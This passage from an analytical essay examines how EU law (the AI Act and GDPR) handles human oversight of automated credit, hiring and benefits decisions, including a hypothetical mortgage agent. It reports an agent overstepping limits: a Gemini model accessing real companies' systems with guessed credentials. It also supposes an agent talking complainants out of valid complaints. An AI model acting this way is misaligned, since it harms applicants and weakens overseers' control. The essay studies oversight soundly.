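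Under this arrangement, the other 8,000 decisions become solely automated, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for them. The 100 applicants in that group who receive wrong decisions will get a human review only if they ask for one. The approach with the fewest errors therefore gives fewer people a human decision than another approach would.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

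Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in a 2022 article about government algorithms. *Humanwashing* summarises him as arguing that oversight rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules fail and also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can adopt a poor system, point to the human reviewer, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

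The last row of the table shows how this could happen. A benefits office would struggle to defend a system that gets 30 per cent of claims wrong. If it adds a reviewer, almost a quarter of the decisions are still wrong, but the office can say that a person checks every case, which sounds safe, and it can blame the reviewer when a claimant complains.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers who ran the American CV experiment, similarly argues that rules calling for a human in the loop in hiring fall short because people can't adequately spot and correct an AI's bias.

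Green's critique fits the GDPR better than the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a company an incentive to add a reviewer, whereas under the AI Act a high-risk system stays high-risk even with a reviewer and must still meet the Act's other requirements. But those requirements don't guarantee a low error rate, and an understaffed authority may be tempted to accept a well-described review procedure as evidence that the system works properly.

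Defenders of human review, including Gaudeul and colleagues, reply that it fails when organisations leave it to individuals, and that better design, training and institutional checks can make it work. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend rules on when to override, a way for reviewers to explain their overrides, data on each reviewer's performance, and regular monitoring of the combined results. The Danish recruiters also reduced the imbalance in the AI's suggestions, which is evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim.

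The two sides are closer than they seem, because Green doesn't want agencies to remove reviewers from every decision. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and letting the public examine that evidence. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment requires only a description of the oversight. Green's requirement seems better. A bank or benefits office could meet it by running a pilot on past cases to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

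### Which remedies have helped

The best-supported remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research before testing similar methods on language models, reports that this reduces over-reliance. Reviewing cases unaided takes longer, so an organisation that introduced AI to save that work may resist. It could use the method only for a sample of cases or for doubtful ones.

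Explanations can make people rely on the AI too much, according to the same review, but they help when checking the answer is easier than solving the task. For example, an officer can quickly check "monthly income €1,300, from the March payslip" against the payslip, but "unusual spending pattern" gives her little to check. In the European experiment, the professionals' choices didn't improve even though the AI graded each characteristic separately.

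Warnings had little effect in the European experiment. The professionals knew that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, but followed it as often as the fair one. The Americans received no warning, but even those who thought the advice was poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against White applicants. Both results support Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about making awareness of automation bias a central aim.

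Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a five-minute test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. They chose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The study therefore gives employers little reason to rely on such a test to correct a biased ranking.

The European team's recommendations remain largely untested, because its experiment didn't compare reviewers who had guidance or feedback with reviewers who had neither. Feedback would be easier to test than guidance. An employer could show half of its reviewers their results on planted errors each month, then check after six months whether this group catches more errors than the other half without reversing more correct decisions.

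## An AI agent that handles an application from start to finish

In the experiments on human review, the software made one recommendation at a time and a person responded to it. An *AI agent*, by contrast, receives a goal, plans the steps itself and carries them out with tools such as email and databases. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, so an agent is high-risk if it meets the usual conditions. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

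### One mortgage application in five steps

Suppose a bank starts using an agent for mortgage applications in early 2028. A nurse who earns €3,000 a month applies for €210,000 to buy a flat. She would repay about €1,000 a month, and the bank lends only if repayments take no more than 35 per cent of an applicant's average income over six months. Hers would take 33 per cent.

The nurse uploads her bank statements, but the page with her June salary is missing. The bank has told the agent to close files within 24 hours, so the agent doesn't ask for the page and counts June as a month without income. This lowers her calculated average income to €2,500. The repayments would take 40 per cent of that, so the agent refuses the loan.

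A person could intervene at any of the five steps.

| Step | Approve beforehand | Monitor | Reverse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects documents | An officer confirms that the file is complete | Count files with missing pages | Easy until the refusal goes out |
| Queries databases | An officer approves unusual queries | Check which databases the agent uses | Impossible if an outsider has learned of the application |
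| Scores the applicant | An officer checks the input figures | Compare scores from week to week | Recalculate the score |
| Writes and sends the refusal | An officer approves the letter | Track the reasons for refusal | Withdraw the letter, though the flat may be gone |
| Answers the complaint | An officer writes the answer | Track how many complaints the agent closes | Reopen the file |

If the bank requires approval only for the letter, the officer sees a correct calculation based on an incorrect income figure. She would have to count the pages of the bank statements to find the mistake. Checking the file for completeness at the start would have taken a minute or two and prevented the error.

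If nobody approves anything, the refusal is a solely automated decision and the bank needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. The agent's answer to the complaint can't count as the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires. The nurse also can't use the right to human review in the Consumer Credit Directive, because that directive excludes mortgages.

### Why the harmless steps count

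The rule on linked modules in paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines prevents a provider from splitting the agent into five smaller ones and calling only the scoring agent high-risk. A provider might try this because collecting documents looks like one of the procedural or preparatory tasks that the Commission exempts. But the Commission also applies the rule to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

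In the nurse's application, the scoring step worked correctly with the figures it received, but another step failed. If scoring were the only high-risk part, the Act's requirements on oversight, logging and accuracy would not cover that other step.

A separable function can still be exempt, and a tool that books branch appointments would probably qualify. But an agent may choose its tools while it works, so its provider can't always know in advance which ones will affect the score. If the agent can read the appointment notes and use them in its assessment, the booking tool is no longer clearly separate.

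### When the bank becomes the provider

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot determines its intended purpose and so may take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's draft, whether the user becomes the provider depends on whether the seller has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the same test that applies to the chatbot that bank staff used to assess loan applicants. If the seller has excluded them, the bank becomes the agent's provider under Article 25(1)(c); otherwise, the seller is the provider and the bank is only the deployer. A bank that builds the agent itself from a general-purpose model and uses it under its own name is the provider from the start.

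Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provider's duties in Article 16. The bank would have to design the agent to meet the requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would also have to prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. For credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body.

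Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the internal governance rules of financial services law is treated as having most of the required quality management system. It still needs the AI Act's own arrangements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

The bank also remains the deployer, so it has to follow instructions for use that it wrote itself. This removes a check that exists when the provider and deployer are separate companies. If its instructions said only that "staff monitor the agent", its deployer duties would add little, although an authority could still find that the design breached Article 14.

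#### How much help the bank can demand

Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The duty applies, for example, if it designed an agent for customer service and never said that buyers must not turn it into a high-risk system.

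Article 25(4) may help the bank in other cases, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amending text published by the Council of the EU (2026) adds suppliers of AI models to this paragraph. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the model under an open licence. A bank that downloads such a model may find it hard to get the developer to sign an agreement. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles defined in the Act.

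### Can anyone control an agent as Article 14 requires?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The abilities the article lists, such as monitoring a system, reversing its output and stopping it, are useful only if a person can follow the agent's actions in real time and halt or undo them.

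They doubt that either condition will usually hold. Agents, sometimes acting in groups, can act faster than people can read, and people have a limited understanding of how agents decide. An emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if someone foresaw those events. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

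The paper's opening example is an office shop that Anthropic had its Claude model run in 2025. The agent found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the shop lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Today's models are much more capable, so these losses are a poor guide to how a mortgage agent would perform in 2028. But they suggest a bank shouldn't assume a second agent can supervise the first. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons in any case.

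The article's wording supports Gardhouse and colleagues on what overseers must be able to do. But it makes effective oversight a condition of selling or using a high-risk system, which doesn't imply that every agent can be controlled. If nobody can effectively oversee a mortgage agent, the agent doesn't comply, and the provider has to redesign it or keep it off the market. The mortgage agent is also easier to control than their general argument suggests, because the bank can block its outgoing mail within seconds without understanding its reasoning.

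They also argue that deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That seems to understate deployers' duties under Article 26, which requires them to follow the instructions for use and refers to their "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

Their criticism of the accuracy requirement in Article 15 is more persuasive. A provider can test a credit score against past repayments, but many of an agent's tasks have no such standard to test against. The provider could truthfully state in the instructions how accurate the mortgage agent's scores are without indicating how often the agent fails to ask for a missing page.

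### Limits beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that having people supervise an agent's every action would defeat its purpose. The colleagues include Laux, who co-wrote the earlier papers on gates and switches and on automation bias. Together they propose that people set limits before the agent starts, let it work within them, and inspect the results to improve the limits. They call the written limits a *normative agenda*, which has four kinds of content. The bank's agenda might include the entries below.

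| Content | Entry for the mortgage agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Decide applications correctly; speed comes second |
| Boundaries | Query the credit agency and land register; never contact an employer |
| Considerations | A gap in someone's papers is not evidence of a gap in income |
| Triggers for human involvement | A missing page, contradictory figures, or any complaint |

Under this agenda, the nurse's file would go to an officer before the agent calculated anything. Anticipatory oversight still uses human intervention, but people decide in advance when it happens.

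Inspection is meant to find problems that no single action reveals. In the paper's example, an agent manages a researcher's calendar and declines meetings, each for a good reason. Over a week, it disproportionately declines meetings with students who want supervision, which she has a duty to provide. At the bank, an inspector might find that the agent refuses applicants who photograph their documents with a phone far more often than those who upload files from a computer.

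The proposal assumes that the bank can put its limits into words, that the agent will keep to them, and that someone will read the results. The second assumption is the most doubtful. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a Google cybersecurity test, using guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. An instruction never to contact employers is therefore weaker protection than a mail system that blocks such messages. Baum and colleagues also call for technical barriers like this. They think current agents probably don't meet their conditions and conclude that, if this kind of oversight proves necessary, organisations should delay high-risk uses until agents do.

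They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, in which a company completes the paperwork without changing what the agent does. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can cover an institution such as a bank. Neither their paper nor *Regulating AI Agents* tests an agent on real applications for loans, jobs or benefits.

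#### Does Article 14 allow this?

Baum and colleagues match their conditions to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). They leave out awareness of automation bias, although an inspector who reads an agent's own account of its work may trust that account too much.

The wording of Article 14 supports their proposal as one part of oversight. Article 14(3) allows measures that the provider builds in before sale, and requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy and context. But people must also be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". If a bank only set good limits in January and inspected the results in June, nobody could do this for an application decided in March. The bank would also need the triggers, a working way to stop the agent, and staff available to use both.

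If the bank had bought a finished mortgage agent, writing the agenda might count as a substantial modification under Article 25, which would make the bank the provider. Baum and colleagues leave this open. It probably wouldn't count as one if the original provider had planned for customers to set such limits and had covered them in its conformity assessment. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain among the Commission's plans, and these could settle the question.

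### When an override comes too late

The bank can reverse a refusal at any time, but it can't always reverse the effects. Suppose the seller has reserved the flat for the nurse for ten days. The agent refuses her on day two, and by the time an officer overturns the refusal on day fourteen, someone else has bought the flat. Switching off the agent can have similar effects, because other applicants may miss their deadlines if nobody takes over its files. A "safe state" for this agent therefore has to include both a list of urgent files and officers who can decide them.

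An agent can also work too fast for a person to judge each action. If it handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day and takes 60 actions for each, it performs 50 actions a minute. A person can still notice a pattern, but the agent continues to work in the meantime.

Suppose an update causes the agent to miscount income in one application in ten, which leads to 40 wrong refusals a day. If an officer notices at the end of the third day and presses the stop button, 120 people have already received wrong refusals. Holding every refusal letter for two days would keep 80 of those 120 letters from going out. The delay would help the nurse little if nobody looked at her file during those two days.

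Random inspection could help officers notice errors sooner. If an error affects one application in ten and officers read 30 files a day, the chance that they see no affected files that day is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. For an error that affects one application in a hundred, the chance is about 74 per cent. Inspection therefore finds common errors quickly, while rare ones can continue for days or weeks.

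An override that depends on complaints is even weaker. Perhaps six of the 120 people complain. If the agent answers them and persuades four that its calculation was right, a person reviews only two cases. The bank could truthfully say that every applicant had access to human review and that few used it, although no person had reviewed the other 118 cases.

Part of the remedy is for the bank to write "we found no salary for June" instead of "your income is too low", so that the nurse knows exactly what went wrong and can contest it. The bank should also send complaints straight to a person and search for similar cases whenever a complaint turns out to be justified. Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply, but it doesn't expressly require the provider to reopen refusals the system has already sent. Unless the bank looks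 for them, the other 118 people may never learn that it refused them by mistake.
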